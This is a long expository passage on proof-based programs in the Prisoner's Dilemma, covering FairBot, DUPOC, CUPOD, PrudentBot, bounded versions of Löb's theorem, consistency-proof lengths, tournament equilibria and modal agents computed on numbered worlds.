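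Critch and colleagues found the sentence Ψ hard to relate to what the programs are doing, and asked whether Löb's theorem can be proved without it. For a slightly different program, mutual cooperation can be proved without Ψ. *Is there only one FairBot?* discusses James Payor's condition for cooperation. Under this condition, each program cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x, where x is the statement that both programs cooperate.

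1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, by ordinary logic. So if x is provable, □x → x is provable.
2. If □x → x is provable, both programs cooperate, so x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together show that if x is provable, it is true. This is □x → x, so PA has now proved □x → x.
4. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

By Löb's theorem, □x → x is provable exactly when x is, so Payor's condition is equivalent to requiring a proof that both cooperate.

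### A version that always halts

DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs. On any opponent, it does the following:

1. It goes through every string of at most k symbols and checks whether the string is a proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k).
2. If it finds such a proof, it cooperates.
3. If it reaches the end of the list, it defects.

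The list is finite, so DUPOC(k) always halts. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable, so no opponent can get more than 2 against it. Two copies that cooperate are therefore in equilibrium.

Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, so it no longer shows that the two copies cooperate. If the shortest proof had k + 1 symbols, both copies would miss it and defect. Barasz and colleagues relied on the fact that bounded versions of the theorem exist, and did not work out how long the proofs would be.

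### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved a version that keeps track of proof lengths. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙp[k] be the statement that p[k] has a proof of at most n symbols. Let f be a computable, increasing function for which f(k) eventually stays above a suitable multiple of log k. The theorem is:

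If the proof system proves that □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] for all k above some number k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that it proves p[k] for all k above k₂.

For DUPOC, p[k] is the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy, and f(k) is k. The condition holds because DUPOC(k) cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program cooperates. The theorem then shows that two copies cooperate for every k above k₂.

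Critch and colleagues list what the theorem assumes about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as ordinary decimal notation does.
- It allows abbreviations in proofs.
- If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can verify that proof in at most e·n symbols, where e is a constant.

The last assumption matters most, because the proof of Löb's theorem involves a proof about another proof. In the bounded version, Ψ becomes the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most g symbols, then p[k]", and g has to satisfy two requirements.

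The first is that Ψ must have a proof of at most g symbols. The argument gives a single proof of Ψ for all large k, and this proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k means writing k into it, which adds a number of symbols proportional to log k.

The second requirement is that the proof of p[k] must fit within k symbols. It contains the proof of Ψ (up to g symbols), a verification of that proof (up to e·g symbols), and a few more lines. If g is a large enough multiple of log k, both requirements hold once k is large, since k grows much faster than log k.

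Duclaux and colleagues replaced these general assumptions with a specific proof system, an extension of PA with symbols for the two actions. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that DUPOC cooperates with itself. They also proved that the number of symbols needed to verify a proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in n, rather than assuming that it is e·n. This bound is much weaker but sufficient, because the argument only verifies proofs that are very short compared with k. Proving the bound took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

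### How large the limit must be

Duclaux and colleagues proved that the threshold k₂ exists, but nobody has calculated it. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, had worried that the threshold might be a "non-standard" number, one that is larger than every ordinary number and exists only in some interpretations of PA's axioms. In that case, no actual program would cooperate. The version that Duclaux and colleagues proved rules this out because its threshold is an ordinary whole number.

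In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, which here has to identify both programs. Ten symbols are not enough to prove even that a one-line program always returns the same action. Critch and colleagues reckon that a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, are enough for this in any reasonable proof language.

The existing proofs give little idea of how large k must be for cooperation to start. With a polynomial of degree 16, the second requirement becomes roughly (log k)¹⁶ ≤ k. Even if every constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, k has to reach about 3 × 10³² before this holds. That number comes from the method of proof, and the real threshold could be far lower.

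Levine lists the question as an open problem for mathematicians. A full answer would give explicit constants for a standard proof system. It would also require showing that the system satisfies a condition of Critch's theorem that Levine calls internal domination, and then using a repaired form of Critch's cooperation argument. As a first step, Levine suggests running a bounded search in a weak proof system for two particular programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

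### Which programs cooperate with each other

The proof for two FairBots uses only lines 1 and 2, which describe what each program does if a proof exists. The programs can have different text, programming languages and even proof systems. It is enough that both proof systems can prove everything that PA can, and that PA can prove this about them.

Barasz and colleagues give an example of two FairBots whose proof systems contradict each other. One uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. They still cooperate, because the proof needs only PA, which both systems include. The first system is unsound, since its extra axiom is false, but it is consistent if PA is, so an opponent that halts cannot exploit that FairBot.

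With DUPOC, both players also need a high enough limit to cooperate. If Row's limit is too low for it to find a proof, Row defects. The statement that Row cooperates is then false, so Column can't find a proof of it, however high Column's limit is, and defects too. Two DUPOCs with different limits therefore either both cooperate or both defect.

Critch (2016) proved cooperation for a wider class of programs, called G-fair. Roughly, these are programs that cooperate with any opponent whose cooperation is easy enough to prove. Any two of them cooperate with each other once both their limits exceed some threshold. If a program cooperates but its code is so complicated that no short proof of this exists, DUPOC defects against it and the program gets 0.

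For large k, DUPOC(k) also cooperates with the plain simulator. If DUPOC(k) finds a proof that the simulator cooperates, DUPOC(k) cooperates and the simulator copies it. The statement that the simulator cooperates therefore meets the condition of Critch's theorem. The match always ends because DUPOC(k) halts and the simulator halts soon after.

Two programs can also cooperate when their choices are partly random. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 1/2, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random numbers are independent. With q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

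Against a CliqueBot, which defects because the texts differ, DUPOC does no better than CliqueBot would. Against a program that always cooperates, DUPOC also cooperates if k is large enough, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as FairBot's main fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it.

### The cost of the search

The search that defines DUPOC is too slow to be practical. Critch and colleagues' published code uses an alphabet of 100 characters, so there are about 10²⁰ strings of up to 10 characters. A computer that checked a billion strings a second would take about 3,200 years to check them all, and each additional character multiplies the time by 100. Oesterheld saw this slowness as a possible reason not to use proofs at all.

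Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If the first string both programs check is the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. But a designer would need to know that proof beforehand, and it changes with the details of the two programs, so in practice the search would have to rely on the methods that automated theorem provers use.

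A better search order helps only when the list contains a proof. Before DUPOC defects, it has to reject every string on the list, unless it uses a shortcut, such as also searching in parallel for a proof that the opponent defects. If DUPOC finds one, it can stop, because a sound system cannot also prove that the opponent cooperates.

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that if two DUPOCs used a smarter search, an ordinary computer could run them until both cooperated. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues still considered DUPOC's search impractical to run. They determined the outcomes of matches by proving theorems about the programs in the proof language Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the code for these proofs.

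## What a program does when its proof search fails

DUPOC(k) defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, but a designer could choose the opposite default. Critch and colleagues call the resulting program CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

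### Two copies of CUPOD

CUPOD cooperates when its proof search fails. It defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so if the proof system is sound, it never exploits anyone. DUPOC defects when its search fails and cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, so if the proof system is sound, nobody exploits it.

CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects, so a defector can exploit it when the search fails. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0, because no proof about the opponent fits into ten symbols. CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof, defects and gets 1. But a designer can defeat any fixed limit k by adding more than k symbols of random, unused code to the defecting program. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof has to identify the program it is about, so no proof about the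 padded program fits within the limit. CUPOD(k) therefore cooperates with it and gets 0, while DUPOC(k), which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, gets 1.

When CUPOD plays against a copy of itself, each copy defects only if it finds a proof that the other defects. When k is very small, neither finds one and both cooperate, but Critch and colleagues proved that both defect when k is large. The proof uses the same bounded version of Löb's theorem that shows two DUPOCs cooperate, with cooperation and defection swapped. If the copies can prove the statement "both copies defect", it comes true, so by the theorem it has a proof, and both copies find it.

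Two copies of CUPOD, the seemingly generous program, therefore get 1 each, while two copies of DUPOC, the suspicious one, get 2 each. Many readers of the paper had expected CUPOD to cooperate more easily. More computing power lowers the payoff for two copies of CUPOD, since they cooperate only when they have too little to prove that the other will defect. Critch and colleagues thought the same could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. They suggested that such institutions adopt DUPOC-like policies before revealing their inner workings.

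### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that for large k, DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. If the two programs were exact mirror images, they would have to play opposite actions, and DUPOC could not be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. They are not exact mirror images, because both use the same proof checker and nothing guarantees that it treats the letters C and D alike. One search might succeed while its mirror image just exceeds the limit.

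Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem for a proof system in which the two actions play exactly the same role. The system adds two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Now take any proof and exchange the two symbols throughout:

- The logical steps remain valid, because they don't depend on which symbol appears in them.
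- The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain the two symbols, so they stay the same.
- The extra axiom turns into its own mirror image, which the system also includes as an axiom.
- The length stays the same, because every symbol counts as one.

The result is a proof of the mirror-image statement with exactly the same length.

One more step is necessary because proofs refer to programs by code numbers, and exchanging the action symbols does not change a number. A statement about DUPOC would remain a statement about DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a name that contains the action symbols, so that the exchange turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k). The outcome of the match then follows:

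1. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it. CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against it. These statements are mirror images, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DUPOC(k) would cooperate although CUPOD(k) had proved that it defects. A sound system does not prove false statements, so this is impossible.
3. Both searches therefore fail, and each program plays its default. DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

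This holds for every k. More generally, any program and its mirror image play opposite actions against each other. The result settles the open problem only for this proof system. The argument does not apply to a system where, for example, one action has a longer name than the other.

For large k, a player choosing between the two programs faces these payoffs:

| | Column submits DUPOC | Column submits CUPOD |
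|---|---|---|
| **Row submits DUPOC** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Row submits CUPOD** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

DUPOC is the better choice whatever the other player submits, and if both choose it, both get 2. When k is too small for any proof, DUPOC always defects and CUPOD always cooperates, so choosing between them is the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising k swaps the payoffs that two DUPOCs get with those that two CUPODs get. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, both changes happen at the same k because each match is the other with cooperation and defection swapped.

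### Searching for a conditional statement

Critch and colleagues also designed programs that search for a proof of an "if" statement. CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Two such programs cooperate with each other for large k, even though each makes its cooperation depend on the other's. CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC, and it is unexploitable.

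DIMCID(k), "defect if my cooperation implies defection", defects when it can prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program. Critch and colleagues had wrongly stated, as an easy example, that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

DIMCID defects against every opponent because, in formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore needs only about one more line to prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", which makes DIMCID defect. So DIMCID defects if it can prove that it defects, and by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists. CIMCIC does not have this problem. A short proof that it defects would make it cooperate, so no such proof exists.

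This also settled the match between DUPOC and DIMCID, another open problem from 2022. DIMCID defects, so DUPOC finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and therefore DUPOC defects too.

### DUPOC and its contrary program

Every total program gets its own contrary program wrong. For DUPOC(k), the contrary program K runs DUPOC(k) on K's source code and then outputs the opposite action.

If DUPOC(k) found a proof that K cooperates, it would cooperate and K would defect, so the system would have proved something false. In a sound system, the search must therefore fail. DUPOC(k) then defects and K cooperates, so DUPOC(k) gets 3 and K gets 0.

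"K cooperates" is true, and it is provable because K halts. But every proof has more than k symbols, because otherwise DUPOC(k) would have found one. A DUPOC with a much higher limit could find a proof and cooperate with K, but it would have its own contrary program.

CUPOD makes the opposite error. If it found a proof that its contrary program defects, it would defect, and the contrary program would cooperate, contradicting the proof. So CUPOD's search also fails, and it cooperates with a defector and gets 0. Neither program can avoid its error, but the default action determines which player the error hurts.

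### Why a failed search is hard to certify

Some of DUPOC's opponents also search for proofs and cooperate by default, but only if their search fails. DUPOC then needs a proof that the opponent's search fails. Such a proof is always possible in principle, because it can list every candidate proof and verify that none works. But as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. A proof that lists all the candidates of up to k symbols is far too long for DUPOC(k) to find.

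There may be shorter proofs, but Duclaux and colleagues show with a program called AntiBot that they cannot always fit within k symbols. AntiBot(k) does the following:

1. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot(k) defects against its own copy.
2. If it finds one, it cooperates.
3. If it finds none, it defects.

When AntiBot(k) plays against its own copy, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the copy defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the proved statement would be false, which soundness rules out. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot(k) defects. This means that "AntiBot(k) defects against its own copy" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails, and that AntiBot(k) therefore defects, would also prove this statement, so it must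 have more than k symbols.

AntiBot shows only that not every failed search has a certificate within the same limit. It does not show how much longer the certificate must be in AntiBot's case, or whether other failed searches have shorter ones.

Proving that a search fails can be difficult even in the simplest case. When DUPOC(k) faces a program that always defects, it searches for a proof that this program cooperates and finds none. Suppose an opponent's behaviour depends on this failure, so DUPOC has to prove that its own search fails. A short proof shows that the always-defecting program defects, so a proof that it cooperates would create a contradiction. One way to certify the failure is therefore to prove that the system contains no contradiction of up to roughly k symbols.

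### The length of consistency proofs

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A consistent system like Peano Arithmetic can prove Con(10), Con(1,000) or any other single case, because each requires only a finite check. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove that Con(n) holds for every n.

In 1979, Harvey Friedman proved that a system's shortest proof of its own Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) reviews this result and Pudlák's proof that a polynomial number is enough for a wide class of systems, including Peano Arithmetic. The lower bound uses the sentence "I have no proof of at most n symbols", which is true for the same reason that AntiBot defects.

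The upper bound holds because a proof of n symbols can contain only statements of limited complexity. Peano Arithmetic can define truth for statements up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its statements at once. It can therefore prove that the axioms in such a proof are true and that each step preserves truth, and hence that the last line cannot be a contradiction.

The important question for DUPOC is whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols, and the known bounds do not settle it. Even a proof of 2n symbols would be too long if both programs have the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem and know of no solution.

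The certificates may need to be much longer if the opponent searches in a stronger proof system than DUPOC's. Pudlák conjectured that when one system is sufficiently weaker than another, the weaker system has no polynomial-length proofs of the stronger system's Con(n). Proving this conjecture would also prove that P is not equal to NP, so a proof is likely to be very hard to find. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers someone who doubts Peano Arithmetic but trusts a weaker system. If the conjecture is true, any proof this person accepts would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

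### A match that depends on an open question

CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. The search must fail against DUPOC(k), which is a different program, so CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with it.

DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its own search of up to k symbols fails. If DUPOC finds a proof, both cooperate. If not, DUPOC defects and gets a payoff of 3. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine which happens, but they proved that if DUPOC finds a proof, the proof system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, for an n just below k. Showing that the two programs cooperate would therefore solve the bounded consistency problem.

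The difficulty comes from how CupodTrollBot identifies its opponent. If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, DUPOC would need only a short proof that they differ. The difficulty also depends on the two limits being similar. Pudlák's upper bound implies that a DUPOC whose limit was a large enough power of k should find the proof and cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues found the same obstacle in other matches. One is CUPOD against CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues had left open:

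- If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC finds none but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

A bounded version of PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds two proofs, each at most k symbols long. One must show that the opponent cooperates with it, and the other that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Two copies may fail to cooperate, because each has to prove that the other's proof search fails against the program that always defects. The original PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system for this step.

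### Eight programs against each other

To see how much the choice of program matters overall, Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of every match in a library of eight programs. Besides DUPOC and CUPOD, the library contains CooperateBot, which always cooperates, DefectBot, which always defects, and four programs that simulate their opponent against fixed test programs:

- TitForTatBot does to its opponent what the opponent does to CooperateBot.
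- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against every program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with any other program that cooperates with CooperateBot or a plain simulator, and defects against the rest.

The table gives the outcomes for large k, with the row program's action first. The proof-searching programs all have the same limit.

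| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CC |
| **Defect** | DC | DD | DD | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| **TitForTat** | CC | DD | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC |
| **DBot** | DC | CD | CD | DD | CD | CD | CD* | CC |
| **OBot** | CC | DD | DC | DC | DD | DC | DD | DD |
| **EBot** | DC | DD | CD | DC | CD | CC | CD* | CC |
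| **DUPOC** | CC | DD | CC | DC* | DD | DC* | CC | DC |
| **CUPOD** | CC | DD | CC | CC | DD | CC | CD | DD |

The outcomes marked with an asterisk depend on the bounded consistency problem. DBot and EBot cooperate with DUPOC because DUPOC defects against DefectBot, which it does because its proof search fails. The table assumes that DUPOC cannot prove within its limit that this search fails. If it can, both matches end in mutual cooperation.

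With Howard's payoffs, DUPOC's row adds up to 17 points, more than any other. CUPOD's adds up to 11, one less than DefectBot's. DUPOC gains from the two uncertain matches, where it fails to prove that its opponent will cooperate and so defects against a cooperator. If it could find those proofs, its total would fall to 15, the same as TitForTatBot's and OBot's.

Duclaux and colleagues then looked for equilibria in which each player may choose a program at random. They used slightly different payoffs, with 0 instead of 1 for mutual defection and −1 instead of 0 for a player whose opponent exploits it. The equilibria form three groups:

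- Both players always cooperate and get 2. They submit DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both.
- Both players submit CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches, and each player averages 1.5.
- Both players always defect and get 0. They submit DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. To see where the 1/9 comes from, suppose Column submits CooperateBot with probability x, TitForTatBot with probability y and DUPOC the rest of the time. Row gets 2 by submitting any of these three programs. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against the other two, so it averages 3x. OBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and nothing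 against DUPOC, so it averages 2x + 3y. For an equilibrium, neither average can be more than 2:

3x ≤ 2 and 2x + 3y ≤ 2.

The largest value of x + y that meets both conditions is 8/9, with x = 2/3 and y = 2/9, so at least 1/9 is left for DUPOC. With Howard's payoffs, where mutual defection is less bad, the same calculation gives at least 1/4.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which do just as well as DUPOC once the defectors are gone. When DUPOC could instead certify its failed searches, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end of the simulation.

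Adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DUPOC lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation from 100% to 97.5%. The program that targets DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, every population cooperated again. CIMCIC plays the same actions as DUPOC against all eight original programs, but its text differs, so the program that targets DUPOC cooperates with it.

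## Programs defined by provability formulas

When proof searches have a length limit, almost every pair of proof-searching programs needs its own theorem, and some outcomes depend on an open question about how long proofs have to be. Both problems disappear if the searches have no limit and the players are written in a narrower language. Barasz and colleagues introduced such a language, in which a short calculation gives the result of a match. They call its players modal agents, after modal logic, the study of notions such as "necessarily" and "provably".

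### The language

A modal agent cooperates if a certain formula is true and defects if it is false. The formula can contain "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, which stands for "PA proves that". It can also contain statements that the opponent cooperates with some program, but every such statement must be inside a □. Therefore the agent can react to what is provable about the opponent's action, but not to the action itself.

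Against an opponent X, these agents cooperate under the following conditions:

- CooperateBot: always.
- DefectBot: never.
- FairBot: □(X cooperates with FairBot).
- PrudentBot: □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot).

PrudentBot's formula belongs to the language because "PA is consistent" means "not □(a contradiction)". Its second condition is equivalent to requiring a proof in PA+1, a stronger system that adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

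PrudentBot's definition refers to a match between its opponent and a third program, DefectBot. To prevent circular definitions, Barasz and colleagues give each agent a rank. The definition of a rank 0 agent can refer only to how the opponent acts towards the agent itself. The definition of a higher-ranked agent can also refer to how the opponent acts towards agents of lower rank. FairBot has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 1.

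### Why every match has exactly one outcome

When policies respond directly to the other player's action, there may be no consistent outcome, or several, as when two players imitate each other. Modal agents avoid both problems because they respond only to what is provable. Let p be the statement that a program cooperates with its own copy. For FairBot, p is true if and only if □p is true. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem shows that it is, so FairBot cooperates with its copy. Another program cooperates unless PA proves that its copy cooperates. For this program, p is true if and only if □p is false, so p asserts its own unprovability, like the sentence Gödel used. Such a sentence is true but unprovable, so this program also cooperates with its copy.

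Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the general result, the fixed-point theorem, in 1975. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it covers every equation of the form "p if and only if A(p)" in which every occurrence of p in A(p) is inside a □. Every such equation has a solution that doesn't contain p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For Gödel's equation, the solution is "PA is consistent".

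A match between modal agents X and Y gives two equations, one for each player's action. Substituting one into the other leaves a single equation, which has exactly one solution. If the formulas mention third agents, one solves those matches first. This process ends because those matches involve agents of lower rank. The outcome depends only on the two formulas, not on how the code is written.

The theorem can also reveal that two definitions describe the same agent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes a "Payorian FairBot", which cooperates if PA proves the following: if it is provable that this agent cooperates, then the opponent cooperates. This looks like a more elaborate agent than FairBot. Let q be the statement that the opponent cooperates. FairBot's action, □q, solves the new agent's equation if □q is equivalent to □(□□q → q):

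1. If PA proves q, it also proves □□q → q, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
2. Conversely, suppose PA proves □□q → q. PA can also prove □q → □□q, because it can check proofs. Together these give □q → q, and by Löb's theorem PA proves q.

Since the solution is unique, the Payorian FairBot is simply FairBot.

### Working out a match on numbered worlds

No algorithm can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether PA proves it. But the language of modal agents can express very few of these statements. It cannot express "program p halts", for example, so a match between modal agents cannot encode the halting problem.

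Logicians call the logic of □ GL, after Gödel and Löb. It captures exactly what PA can prove about its own provability in a language with no other arithmetic. GL has a decision procedure, which tests formulas on finite collections of "worlds" instead of searching for proofs. For a match between two modal agents, it is enough to place the worlds in a row, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one rule:

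□S is true at world n if S is true at every world below n.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so □S is true there for every S, even a contradiction. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out. At every higher world, "PA is consistent" is true.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. At world 0, mark every □ statement as true and work out both players' actions.
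2. At the next world, keep a □ statement true only if it was true at the previous world and the statement inside it was true there as well. Work out the actions again.
3. Repeat step 2 until no □ statement changes. The actions at this point are the outcome of the match.

The table shows the first player's action in three matches:

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | All higher worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
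| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |

Two FairBots both cooperate at world 0, where everything counts as provable. At every later world, each cooperates because the other cooperated at all earlier worlds. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at world 0, but it defects from world 1 on because DefectBot defected at world 0.

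PrudentBot's first condition always holds against CooperateBot. Its second condition requires a proof of "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". This conditional is true at world 0 only because PA is inconsistent there. It is false at world 1, because PA is consistent there and CooperateBot cooperates with everybody. Only world 0 is below world 1, so PrudentBot still cooperates at world 1. It defects from world 2 onward, because the conditional is false at world 1.

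The calculation always ends. A □ statement can change from true to false but never back, and the changes at the next world depend only on which □ statements are true at the current one. If none changes from one world to the next, none will change later. A match with m different □ statements therefore settles by world m. The actions can repeat before the match settles, as PrudentBot's do at worlds 0 and 1, so a repeated action isn't enough to end the calculation.

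The final actions are the real ones because each can be proved in PA or in one of the stronger systems PA+1, PA+2 and so on, all of which are sound. The axioms of PA+n hold at world n and every world above it, so PA+n proves any statement about a match that is true from world n on. For example, PA proves that two FairBots cooperate, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

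TrollBot is an example of how to handle a third agent. It cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction to the subject, leaves it as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. Against DefectBot, which never cooperates, TrollBot plays C at world 0 and D from world 1 on. Against its own copy, TrollBot plays C at a given world if it plays C against DefectBot at all lower worlds. It therefore plays C at worlds 0 and 1 and D from world 2 on, so it does not cooperate with itself.

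### How hard the calculation is

Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. This means that the memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved within a polynomial memory limit. No known algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time.

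A match is easier to decide than an arbitrary formula because the players' formulas determine every truth value. The procedure needs only one pass up the row of worlds, which has at most one more world than there are □ statements. An arbitrary formula can contain letters that stand for unspecified statements, so the procedure has to consider many combinations of truth values for them.

Two of the 2014 paper's co-authors wrote a Haskell program that calculates these outcomes and used it to check their results. Critch and colleagues note that the program is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of agents. In 2026, A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in the proof checker Lean to verify theorems about them rather than calculate individual matches. Duclaux and colleagues point out that Berns's version, like the original theory, assumes unlimited proof searches and so does not represent proof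 lengths.

The calculation can also settle matches that the players could never finish. Against DefectBot, FairBot searches forever for a proof, but a referee who has both formulas can determine that FairBot defects by checking only two or three worlds. A player that received its opponent's formula and did this calculation, instead of searching for proofs, would always halt.

The usual contrary program reacts directly to its opponent's action, so it can't be written in this language. The nearest equivalent is an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against this agent, FairBot cooperates at world 0 and defects from world 1 on. The other agent defects at worlds 0 and 1 and cooperates from world 2 on. FairBot therefore gets 3 and the other agent gets 0, the same result as when DUPOC plays its own contrary program.

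### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot. It gets 8 points in total against these four opponents, one more than FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot and so misses the extra point for defecting. PrudentBot's first condition alone makes it unexploitable, since it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates.

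Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend defecting against CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated into something that put its host in hospital, where it might have started an outbreak, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Barasz and colleagues add that if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and adjust its mutations accordingly, it would no longer be a CooperateBot, and one might well negotiate with it.

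PrudentBot tells CooperateBot and FairBot apart by checking whether its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this check, but FairBot passes because its cooperation depends on what the other player does.

### Why one check needs a stronger system

Suppose a simpler version of PrudentBot made both checks in PA. To cooperate with its own copy, it would need a proof in PA that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect, but only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that the copy defects, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

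The same problem appears in the numbered worlds. At world 0, the copy cooperates with DefectBot. Any statement PA proves must hold at every world, so PA cannot prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The simpler version therefore defects against its own copy from world 1 on.

PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so its theorems don't have to hold at world 0. From world 1 on, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, its second condition is therefore true at every world, and the two cooperate for the same reason two FairBots do.

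Making both checks in PA+1 would not work, because PrudentBot would then cooperate with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, and PA+1 cannot rule out world 1. The second check has to use a stronger system than the first, and that system can be much stronger. Using PA+10 for the second check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. It would not make PrudentBot exploitable, because the first check would still be in PA.

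Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs with bounded proof searches, given the right bounds. This is uncertain for PrudentBot, because a bounded version can't switch to a stronger proof system for its second check. It can only use a higher bound, as Duclaux and colleagues observe.

### Agents that can't recognise text

Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they play the same action against every opponent. They prove that every modal agent plays the same action against both programs in such a pair.

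CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because no formula about provable actions can distinguish CliqueBot's source code from a reworded version that behaves exactly the same way.

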